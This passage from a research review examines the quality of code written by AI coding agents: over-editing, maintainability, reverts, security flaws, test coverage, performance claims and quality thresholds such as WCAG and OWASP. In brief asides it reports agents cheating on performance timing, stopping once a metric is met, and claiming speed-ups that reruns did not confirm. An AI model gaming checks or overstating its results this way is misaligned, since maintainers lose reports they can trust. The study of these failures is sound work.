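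Chen and colleagues conclude that agents make the smallest change that meets the immediate requirement and don't put effort into the structure of the code. However, they instructed the programming agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. They also prohibited it from running tests, so it could not check whether it had broken anything. A programmer under the same rules might also leave the structure alone and cause regressions. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company in every case, so whatever ability the benchmark measures is improving.

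### Whether agents write code that nobody needs

The agents in SWE-CI wrote shorter patches than people did, while those in SlopCodeBench wrote repetitive code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models to find out how much of the code was necessary. They divided each patch into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block counted as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They graded human developers' patches in the same way.

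On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But most of the extra edits were tests (61 per cent) or documentation (13 per cent), which a maintainer may welcome. On average, 11 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14 per cent in a developer's. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with larger tasks, about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded in both agents' and developers' patches.

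The ranking depends on what counts as needed. Tests don't cover everything a developer wants, so Goel and colleagues also used a stricter check, which treats a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. On SWE-bench Verified, this turned the agents' 2.3-point advantage into a 4.5-point disadvantage. The stricter check favours the developer, whose patch is the reference, so the fairest conclusion is that agents and developers leave similar amounts of unneeded code.

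Unneeded code can cause harm. Goel and colleagues probed some of the agents' unneeded blocks and found that 89 per cent changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs the tests didn't cover. CodeThread linked this kind of difference in behaviour to failures in the next change. The next programmer also has to work out whether anything depends on such a block before removing it.

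Agents can recognise some of this unneeded code when asked. Goel and colleagues had the models justify every part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models found only 35.5 per cent of the unneeded blocks and may be unable to detect the rest.

### When people extend code written with AI help

The most direct evidence about human programmers comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, randomly assigned, without AI.

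| Result of the second phase | Starting code written with AI | Starting code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean code quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests cover | 70% | 70% |
| Participants' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Borg and colleagues found that quality scores were about 0.1 points higher on the 10-point scale when the code's first author was a habitual AI user, a difference too small to matter much.

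The experiment rules out a very large delay from AI-assisted code but not a moderate one. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A 38-minute delay would add 22 per cent to a job that otherwise takes 173 minutes, which a company would notice. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many participants also took breaks and had to estimate their working time.

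The participants used AI assistants available in late 2024, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. Some let the AI write most of the code, but Borg and colleagues saw no one hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant with 30 years' experience said they had to point out poor code before the assistant improved it. The experiment therefore tested code that a person had supervised and chosen to submit.

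### What could reconcile the results

The studies that found a problem and the experiment that didn't differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Who wrote the starting code | Who made the next change | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeThread | An agent alone, or human programmers | An agent | Whether the change passed its tests |
| SlopCodeBench | An agent alone | The same agent, repeatedly | Tests passed, erosion and verbosity |
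| SWE-CI | Human programmers, then agents | Agents, repeatedly | Tests passed and regressions |
| Echoes of AI | A person with or without AI help | A different person | Time and code quality |

Human supervision is the most obvious explanation. A developer who reads the assistant's code and asks for improvements does some of the work that METR's maintainers did when they requested changes. If that removes most of the problems, AI-assisted code could be as maintainable as any other, while code from an unsupervised agent would still be worse. METR expected feedback to fix many rejected patches, which fits this explanation, but didn't test it.

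People and agents may also have trouble with different things. A person who finds that a function returns a blank instead of an error can stop and investigate, and may lose only ten minutes. An agent might notice this too, but CodeThread allowed it only one attempt at the change and recorded a failure if it missed the problem. Patel and colleagues did not have people extend the agents' code because that would have required recruiting many developers.

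The outcomes are also less comparable than they look. Borg and colleagues analysed only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, and only a third of the people they assigned to the second phase submitted one. If AI-assisted code had made more participants give up or submit something broken, the completion times would not have reflected it, whereas CodeThread counts those failures.

The results may not conflict. CodeThread's average loss was about five points, and the starting code made no difference in most pairs. An experiment with 75 participants would probably not have detected an effect of that size on people. It could still matter over a long project if each change makes the next one slightly harder, but neither SlopCodeBench nor SWE-CI isolates that effect.

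To settle this question, an experiment would have people make several successive changes to code from current agents, with and without human review of the first version. None of these studies did that, and none followed merged code in a live project, where developers make changes because someone needs them.

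## Observation of deployed code: what happens after the task is closed

An experiment usually ends when the grader has run. In a live project, the code stays in use, and other programmers extend it, repair it or undo it. Public projects on GitHub record every change, so researchers can follow agents' work for months after someone merges it. But nobody gave an agent and a person the same task, so any difference between their code may come from the task.

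### Reverts and follow-up changes

A project can revert, or undo, a merged change that turns out badly. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared how often this happened to agents' code and to people's. The sample was 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which five commercial agents opened 33,596 and people opened 4,027. For each merged pull request, Kraishan checked whether the file it changed most had a revert in the next 90 days.

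| Who wrote the code | Merged pull requests followed | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from people's by more than chance would explain, and the code may not be the reason. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents also worked, but about 70 per cent of the agents' pull requests came from other projects, some of which may rarely revert anything. A revert in the same file as a pull request could also have undone somebody else's change.

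Kraishan also counted later commits (saved sets of edits) to the same file, and found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people. Per 100 changed lines, Claude Code's changes had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits, compared with 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the human one 52, so two or three follow-up commits to each would give about the same figures.

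*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) presents contrary evidence. It matched each of 19,816 files in which a comment credits an AI tool with up to two human-written files from the same project, in the same language and of similar length where possible. The two groups had nearly the same structure. For example, the average function had 2.62 independent paths in the AI files and 2.47 in the human ones. The AI-involved commits were smaller and more local than the human ones, yet they needed more modification afterwards.

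The two studies cover different kinds of AI use. In most of the comments that Mao and colleagues found, developers credit general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose code they typically paste in, while the agents Kraishan studied prepared whole pull requests. Follow-up changes are also hard to interpret, because a developer may return to a file because the code was poor, or because people use the feature and want more from it, as Lehman's law of continuing change would predict.

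Bug fixes are a somewhat clearer sign of trouble. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looks at the last commit to the same file before each human bug fix. Claude Code had written that commit 0.33 times as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. At that ratio, if it had written 30 per cent of the commits, it would have written about 10 per cent of those just before a human bug fix. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. However, the previous commit did not necessarily cause the bug, and the count leaves out bugs the agents fixed themselves.

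### Flaws that a scanner can find

Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 per cent, though its pull requests were much longer and so had more lines that could match.

Mao and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that traces how data moves through code. It raised 0.93 high-severity security alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 0.46 per thousand lines of human code, but slightly fewer critical alerts for the AI code. The differences varied by programming language. Neither tool can confirm that an attacker could exploit what it found. Because the tools look for different things, the two results don't show whether agents' code is safer than people's.

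In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed individual flaws over time but had no human comparison group. They scanned the code before and after each of 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 projects. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one new issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89 per cent were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as an unused variable.

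The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The near balance on code smells depends partly on the counting rules. An issue counted as introduced only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, while any issue that disappeared counted as fixed, even if the commit had only deleted the code around it. Two of the researchers also checked by hand 99 of the issues that the scanners had flagged as introduced, and about 86 per cent were real.

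In the latest versions of the projects, 22.7 per cent of the introduced issues remained. The share was 21.3 per cent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 per cent for those older than nine months, so it did not fall steadily with age. Projects may therefore tend to remove an issue early or leave it in place, although the older commits may also have come from different projects and tools than the newer ones.

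One of the security issues, in Microsoft's data-formulator project, resembles the flaw in the shop's login page. Copilot built a database query by inserting a table name that the user supplied, and the code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer replaced it.

### Changes that no test runs

In a live project, all the tests can pass on a pull request because none of them runs the new code. This cannot happen in SWE-bench, where at least one test always depends on the change.

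*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49.6 per cent of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed a program's code in Java or Python also changed its tests. The researchers also ran the projects' tests for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. Existing tests executed 61.5 per cent of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0 per cent in Python. In 64.8 per cent of the Python pull requests, they executed none.

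The agents' own tests helped less than one would expect from their number. Among the pull requests that included tests, average coverage rose from 70.5 to 86.1 per cent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 per cent in Python. But only 22.5 per cent of these Python pull requests gained any coverage. In about three-quarters of the rest, the agent had written new tests that ran other code.

Tests were especially likely to miss error handling. In Python, 81 per cent of the new lines in blocks that catch errors were not run by any test. The figure for Java was 86 per cent, but it is based on only 43 lines. In CodeThread, differences in error handling were also associated with failed follow-up changes, so the missing test coverage may matter to whoever edits the code next.

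The projects are partly to blame, because their own programmers had written the existing tests. The study includes no human pull requests for comparison, and its coverage figures come only from the 44 of 69 projects that the researchers could build and measure.

### What reviewers knew about speed claims

A speed-up is harder to verify than a repaired login page. The program gives the same answers before and after, so a functional check can show only that the change broke nothing. Someone has to time both versions, preferably several times and on realistic workloads, to find out whether the program got faster.

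In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 71,677 agent pull requests opened up to October 2025. They identified 1,262, written by six agents for 582 projects, that were meant to make a product faster or use less memory or other resources. Projects merged 57 per cent of the 1,105 that had been decided.

Evidence of a speed-up seems to have had little influence on these decisions. Only 11 per cent of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark, and projects merged those no more often than the rest. Descriptions reported a measurement for 15 per cent of the merged fixes and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. How often a project had merged earlier pull requests from agents mattered much more. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of them accepted 33 per cent of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90 per cent accepted 84 per cent.

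Many decisions were also fast, with a median time to merge of 1.2 hours. In 209 cases, the person who had started the agent merged its fix within an hour, nearly always without a written comment from anyone. That person may have timed the program privately, but in at least one case this seems unlikely. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays sound, took four minutes to merge a fix that was supposed to cache a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it. The code never wrote to the cache it checked, so the program kept recomputing the data.

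Rejections were no better documented. Nobody gave a reason in 61 per cent of them, and someone asked for a measurement in only 3 per cent.

### Speed-ups that did not hold when researchers ran them

Qi and colleagues then timed 30 merged fixes themselves. They ran the old and new versions 12 times each at three workload sizes and judged each fix on the largest. To pass, a fix had to make the program at least 5 per cent faster, and the difference had to be larger than chance would explain. If the agent had claimed a particular speed-up, the measured range also had to reach it.

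Of the 30 fixes, 18 passed, 3 sped the program up, but by less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or slowed it down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on some input that its tests did not cover. Such a change isn't necessarily a mistake, but a reviewer who trusted the tests would have missed it.

These proportions may not hold for merged fixes in general. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that came with a changed test and that they could run without a network, a database or a user interface. Many of the slow operations on a real shop's website involve all three.

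They also reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and counted a claim as holding if the fix achieved at least half the claimed improvement. The claim held for 6 fixes, held partly for 4 and failed for 13. One change to Opteryx, which runs database queries, made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. Another sped up a tool that lets AI systems use a web browser by a factor of 1.19, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 buttons and other interactive elements on a test page.

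This part of the study was a pilot with only three runs per version. For 16 of the 23 fixes, an AI agent had to invent the workload, so some fixes might have done better on real data. Because the two groups went through different tests, the results can't show whether maintainers merged the better fixes.

Even a performance test may be of little use. An agent's fix to rsbuild, a tool for building websites, came with a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test passed with or without the fix. It would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

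### Whether people measure more than agents

People might leave out the same evidence. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. The sample runs to June 2026 and has equal numbers from both groups in every week. The study counts any reported support for a claim as validation, including an argument from reading the code.

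| Performance pull requests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Gave a performance figure, among those with validation | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Gave a performance figure, among all | about 42% | about 42% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. By this measure, most pull requests from either group gave reviewers no figure to check. The agents relied more on reasoning about the code and used benchmarks less often (46.1 per cent against 57.2 for people), but by the end of the period they used benchmarks about as often as people did. Both groups rarely quantified the downsides of a speed-up, such as the extra memory needed for stored results.

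People reported validation less often when only tidying the code (73.5 per cent) than when targeting a resource such as time or memory (82.8 per cent). Agents reported it about equally often in both cases, so a reviewer can learn less from their validation sections about which changes needed checking.

The 42 per cent is much higher than the 15 to 20 per cent in Qi and colleagues' sample. This could be because Peng and colleagues covered a later period or because they accepted more kinds of figure, including build time and the size of the finished files. A figure in a description is also only a claim, as Qi and colleagues' reruns showed.

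The difference in merge rates doesn't mean that people's speed-ups were better. If a project's history with agents affects its decisions as strongly as Qi and colleagues' results suggest, equally good fixes would be merged at different rates depending on who submitted them.

### A coding tool that became more expensive while its tests passed

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and determines what it sees next. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code. The study used the same model and the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for every release, so any change in the results had to come from the harness or from chance.

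The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Providers generally charge by the token, so a user could pay almost double for the same repairs. The later releases also ran more commands per task, which can make users wait longer.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced some of the declines to particular pull requests, and every pull request they documented had passed all the project's automated checks. Those checks could confirm that a command ran or that a file opened correctly, but none measured how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used, because both depend on how the harness and the model behave together over many steps.

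This fits the description of a specification failure. Token use is easy to count, and the developers could have set a limit, but the completion condition for a pull request did not include one. A likely reason is the computation needed to check one. The five harnesses in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and running even 50 tasks for each release takes a lot of computation.

The case doesn't show that the newer releases were worse overall. Users may have wanted features that SWE-bench tasks never exercise. With 50 tasks, each worth two percentage points, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, but they also used more tokens. The study concerns the quality of a harness, regardless of who wrote its code, so it is evidence about functional checks rather than about how well agents program.

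### Why the comparisons with people are uncertain

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over small, well-specified jobs and keep the difficult ones, agents' code will need fewer repairs even if the agents are worse programmers. Kraishan suggests this as one possible reason the agents did as well as they did. Matching files by project, language and length removes some of the differences between agents' and developers' work, but not the difference in difficulty.

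The labels that separate AI code from human code are also imperfect. Mao and colleagues checked samples of the files they had classified as AI-generated and found that 85 to 88 out of 100 were classified correctly. Liu and colleagues confirmed every label they could check, but their method finds only commits in which the tool left its name. Peng and colleagues removed 3,447 of 28,127 supposedly human pull requests because they showed signs of AI use, and some of the rest may contain AI code without such signs. These errors mix the two groups, which makes them look more alike than they are.

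Most of these studies also follow only merged code. In Kraishan's sample, projects merged 71 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 76 per cent of people's. Reviewers presumably rejected some of the worst work, so a low revert rate is partly a result of their review. Merged code is the right sample for studying what ends up in use, but it can't show what agents produce without review.

Finally, reverts, scanner alerts and follow-up commits are indirect measures. They don't record break-ins, the hours maintainers lost or the customers who gave up on a confusing page, and the data doesn't cover usability at all. The agents are also fairly old, since most of the data on reverts, tests and merged speed-ups comes from 2025.

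### Where the field results match the experiments

The two kinds of evidence agree best on performance. In the benchmarks, agents often stopped too soon or cheated on the timing. In live projects, they submitted changes meant to improve speed that brought no gain, and maintainers merged some of them. The agent was supposed to improve speed in both settings, so a missing request can't explain these failures. Someone declared the task finished without first measuring performance.

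Kraishan found suspicious patterns in only 2.9 per cent of agents' pull requests to live projects, but this is weak evidence that agents' code is secure. A pattern search would miss many of the flaws that the Last Secure Code Benchmark tests for, because no single line need look wrong when, for example, a tool prints a password in a report. Most working solutions on that benchmark were insecure, although the two results are not directly comparable because the benchmark contains only tasks with a known weakness, unlike ordinary pull requests.

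Agents' code looks less maintainable in experiments than in the field. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that passed the tests, whereas projects in Kraishan's sample merged most of the agents' pull requests. However, METR's reviewers were judging strangers' work, while many of the people who merge agents' code in live projects requested it themselves. The small disadvantage that CodeThread measured in the next change would also be hard to see in revert rates. Human supervision may explain some of the difference too, since people had read at least some of the merged code.

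The field studies show that agents are joining projects that often accepted work without checking these qualities before, which experiments on agents alone could not reveal. People's performance pull requests lacked figures about as often as the agents' did, and the tests that missed so much of the agents' Python code were ones the projects already had.

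## Thresholds, checklists and budgets: what the stand-in measures catch and miss

Projects often accept work without checking its speed or security because nobody has decided how fast or secure it needs to be. Engineers can decide this by setting a numeric threshold, adopting a checklist or, for services that run all the time, allowing a fixed amount of failure. Each of these measures is a stand-in for the quality itself and misses part of it.

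### Turning "the site must be fast" into a test

A quality attribute scenario describes one situation and how the system must respond to it. Len Bass and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, introduced the form, and arc42's *Specify Quality Requirements* lists its six elements. The shop could fill them in like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source: who or what causes the event | Customers using phones |
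| Stimulus: the event | They place orders, at 90 requests a second |
| Artifact: the part of the system affected | The order page and the server behind it |
| Environment: the conditions at the time | A sale, with every server working |
| Response: what the system should do | Record the order and display a confirmation |
| Measure: how to judge the response | 95 per cent of confirmations appear within half a second |

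The last row sets the pass mark, but it means little unless the other rows set the test conditions. If the load were left open, for example, a developer might test the page at night with one customer. arc42 also warns that the full template can be impractical, and a large site would need many of these tables.

The consultant Tom Gilb developed another form, called Planguage. Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, argues that engineers can put a number on any quality that comes in degrees, including usability, once they have defined a scale of measure for it. A Planguage version of the shop's requirement might be:

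- Ambition: customers should not abandon an order because the site is slow.
- Scale: seconds from pressing "Place order" to seeing the complete confirmation.
- Meter: time 10,000 orders at 90 requests a second, and find the time within which 95 per cent of them finish.
- Must: one second, beyond which the shop would reject the site.
- Goal: half a second.

The scale needs careful wording. In an example from Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*, a user times a report until all of it has appeared, while the developer times it only until the first part appears. The developer could then call the report fast enough and the user could disagree, even though both measured correctly.

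Even a well-worded threshold leaves some cases out. The shop's limit allows 500 of the 10,000 orders to take any length of time. If the slow ones are the largest orders, the site can meet the limit while its best customers give up.

According to Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, one of Gilb's principles is that "bad numbers beat good words", because people can improve a poor number later. This advice is sound for a team that will revisit the number, but riskier for a coding agent, which may stop once it reaches the number or cheat to reach it, as some agents did when timed.

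According to Gilb's definition in the magazine Methods & Tools, the resources needed tend towards infinity as quality approaches perfection. Gilb doesn't claim that reaching a goal perfects the quality. A goal is the level at which the team has chosen to stop spending resources on improving it.

### Error budgets for a service that keeps running

A scenario usually describes a test that a team runs once, but the shop's site has to work every day. A service-level objective is a target for how well a service performs over a period. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, use the example of a service that must be available 99.9 per cent of the time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so its error budget, the time it may be unavailable, is 0.1 per cent of that, or 43.2 minutes. At 99 per cent the budget would be 432 minutes, and at 99.99 per cent it would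 be 4.32 minutes.

The same arithmetic works for speed. If the shop handles a million requests a month and aims to answer 99 per cent of them within half a second, up to 10,000 can take longer without breaching the target.

Hilton and colleagues, engineers at Google, compare the allowance to a household budget, which people are free to spend. If the shop has been down for 10 minutes this month, it has 33.2 minutes left and can risk releasing a new feature. If it has been down for 50 minutes, the usual policy is to hold back new features and work on reliability. Google's staff credit the idea to their colleague Ben Treynor Sloss. According to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, he realised that 100 per cent is almost always the wrong target.

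A team with an error budget can therefore see when it has done more than enough, which Herley argued nobody can observe about security. But that judgment applies only to the current period, because the shop gets another 43.2 minutes next month whether or not it used this month's. The team can use the budget to decide what to work on now, but never to establish that the work is finished. The budget also works only if the team respects it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes these objectives from agreements with customers, where missing the target has an explicit consequence such as a rebate.

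Totals also don't show who was affected. A forty-minute outage at three in the morning uses as much of the budget as one during a sale, unless the shop counts failed requests instead of minutes. If a blind customer's screen reader can't find the order button, nothing comes off the budget, because the server still answered every request correctly and on time.

Budgets work poorly for security. A team can see an outage, and it ends when the site comes back, but a shop may never notice that its customer data was stolen, and the thief still has the data after the month's budget resets. A team can budget the time it takes to repair known vulnerabilities, but that measures its response, not how many vulnerabilities remain.

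### Accessibility guidelines and the problems blind people meet

The best-known usability checklist, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), covers accessibility, which is how well people with disabilities can use a product. A page passes or fails each WCAG success criterion, such as having a text description for each image. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues tested how many real problems these criteria cover. They had 32 blind people carry out tasks on 16 websites, ten people per site, and recorded 1,383 problems.

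The criteria in WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4 per cent of the problems. The largest uncovered groups were information missing from the page where people expected it and information that appeared somewhere unexpected, which together made up 13.5 per cent of all problems. A computer can check whether a link has a description, but not whether museum visitors expect to find a room number on an exhibit's page.

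In 8.4 per cent of all cases, the page met the criterion that was supposed to prevent the problem. People couldn't tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of those the site had described its links as the guidelines required. Meeting every relevant criterion could have prevented at most 42 per cent of the problems.

Power and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. But the seven sites they treated as conforming, three of which had narrowly failed to conform, averaged 59 problems each, while the other nine averaged 108. With so few sites, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that conformance is useless. The conforming sites may have been simpler, but sites that violated more criteria did tend to have more problems.

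Applying the checklist also takes judgement. Power and colleagues cite an experiment by Brajnik and colleagues in which 49 evaluators applied WCAG 2.0. For half of the criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80 per cent agreement on whether a page had a problem. Experts missed 32 per cent of the true problems. The guidelines have since gained further criteria, so the 50.4 per cent may be out of date, but the new criteria still concern features of a page more than where people expect to find things.

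Automated accessibility checkers cover only part of the list. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that rule-based tools miss errors of meaning, such as an image description that is present but wrong. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, scanned the home pages of a million popular sites and found failures on 94.8 per cent of them. It warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

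### Websites built by coding agents

For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The prompts listed features but did not mention accessibility. The researchers then ran three automated checkers at several points while a script used each site.

Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations, including text with too little contrast against its background. The average site had about 80 faulty elements. Agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but none ran a check for it. The mentions suggest a specification failure rather than a lack of knowledge about accessibility.

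People build inaccessible sites too. WebAIM found low-contrast text on 79.1 per cent of home pages, and Huq and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI models did slightly better than people on small pieces of code. The 90 sites do not show that agents are worse than people, since nobody built the same sites by hand.

The researchers combined their counts into a score. If VP is the share of a site's elements with a violation and CB is the share of the checkable criteria that the site violates, the score is 100 × (1 − (VP + CB)/2). The average was 88.33, but a high score can hide a serious fault. Suppose a shop's page has 100 elements, the tools check 40 criteria, and the only fault is that the order button has no name a screen reader can read aloud. The score is 100 × (1 − (0.01 + 0.025)/2), or 98.25, yet a blind customer may be unable to buy anything.

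Three blind testers also tried some of the sites. These are the results for the versions built without any accessibility instructions:

| Website | Faulty elements found by the tools | Problems reported by the three testers |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2 and 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7 and 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The travel journal had the most faulty elements, but the testers reported the fewest problems on it. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the tools count faults that affect people other than the testers. Low contrast, for example, doesn't affect someone who can't see the screen, but it matters a great deal to someone with poor sight. Three sites are too few to show how well the counts predict people's experience in general.

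Some researchers are trying to replace the checklist with AI systems that use the product. *ScreenAudit* (2025) has a language model examine mobile apps through a screen reader, and the model did better with general accessibility advice than with the WCAG text. In *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025), one AI system builds interfaces and another judges them by attempting 1,560 tasks across 52 applications. Plainer styling, higher contrast and simpler layouts helped the second system succeed. Those changes may also help people, but they improve the interface for the AI judge.

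*Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) trains such a judge on websites into which coding agents had inserted common usability errors. This provides many examples with known answers, but the judge learns to find the errors someone thought to insert, and designers disagree widely about which problems matter.

### The levels of the OWASP security standard

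The nonprofit OWASP maintains the most detailed public security checklist for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard. Companies can use it to guide programmers, to measure how much to trust an application, or to set security requirements in contracts. Version 5.0.0 dates from 30 May 2025.

The standard has three levels. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, Level 1 contains about 20 per cent of the requirements and covers the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities. Level 2 adds about 50 per cent and suits most businesses that handle sensitive data. Level 3 adds the remaining 30 per cent, for systems such as banks and hospitals. The levels are cumulative, so a shop that chooses Level 2 has to meet about 70 per cent of the requirements.

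The requirements are far more specific than "write secure code". Under requirement 1.2.5, for instance, a reviewer must verify that nobody can insert extra instructions into a command the application passes to the operating system. Some models wrote code that allowed this on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. But a checklist can't supply rules that depend on the business, such as which addresses a server may contact.

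Software can also pass a test without meeting the requirement behind it. Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*, gives the example of a login service that sends a six-digit code and allows five guesses. When 50 guesses arrived at almost the same moment, the first version let 47 through, and a tool that looks for unsafe sharing of data reported eight faults. Once the count was stored in a structure designed for simultaneous use, the tool reported no faults and the test passed. But the program still read the count, checked it and wrote it back in separate steps, so two guesses could both be checked against a count of four and both be allowed. The repair met the requirement to share data safely but not the next one, which requires the check and the update to happen in a single step.

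The pass mark can change between versions of a standard. SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* reports that the minimum password length fell from 12 characters to 8, to match US government guidance, although the standard strongly recommends 15. A site that accepted eight-character passwords therefore failed this requirement under the old version and meets it under the new one, with no change to its code. Level 1 used to have 131 requirements and now has fewer, because many teams found it too hard to start with.

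OWASP deleted some requirements as incorrect or impractical, such as one to wipe sensitive data from memory after use. The volunteers removed them after arguing about cost and overlap. Nobody had identified a secure system that did without them, so the deletions don't contradict Herley's claim that no observation can justify removing a security measure from the list.

SoftwareMill notes that under the new version, reviewers cannot rely only on tests from outside the application and also need the code and other internal documents. By that standard, a hidden test suite that attacks the finished program could not establish even Level 1.

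### How well complexity limits predict effort

The usual threshold for maintainability is a limit on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the paths through a function. For simple code, the count equals the number of yes/no decisions plus one. Thomas McCabe introduced the measure in *A Complexity Measure* (1976) and suggested an upper limit of 10, which he called reasonable but not magical. Many tools still use it.

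A programmer can meet the limit without making the code easier to understand. Suppose a function makes 12 decisions and so scores 13. Splitting it into two functions with six decisions each gives each one a score of 7. Both pass, but the next programmer may have to read both to follow what the code does. The split helps if each half does one sensible job, which the score doesn't measure.

In *Questioning Software Maintenance Metrics* (2012), Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus compared measures of maintainability with actual maintenance effort. Four companies had each built a system to do the same job, and the researchers paid six developers to make the same changes to the systems. The measures disagreed about which system was most maintainable. Only larger size and low cohesion (parts that combined unrelated jobs) were strongly associated with greater effort. With only four systems, the study can't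 rule out that the other measures work elsewhere.

In a larger analysis of the same work, *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013), Sjøberg and colleagues found that none of 12 code smells significantly increased the time developers spent on a file, after adjusting for its size and the number of changes. Patel and colleagues likewise found that complexity scores did not explain why agents had more trouble extending agent code.

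The measures do somewhat better at predicting how hard a short piece of code is to read. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) combined data from ten experiments, with about 24,000 judgements of 427 pieces of code. They tested a newer score called cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to decisions nested inside other decisions. Higher scores were associated with longer reading times and worse ratings from readers, but the results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly. A limit on the score may therefore help find functions that deserve a second look, but it is a poor completion condition because a team can satisfy it without making the next change easier.

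### A legal duty that continues after the sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a condition for selling a product and duties that continue after the sale. It covers products with digital elements, such as a smart lock or the software for a shop's tills, but usually not an ordinary website. Manufacturers may not sell these products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A reviewer can check a product against the vulnerabilities publicly known on a particular day.

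The manufacturer must then handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. This includes testing the product's security regularly, repairing vulnerabilities without delay and providing security updates. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

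Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties, including the support period, start on 11 December 2027.

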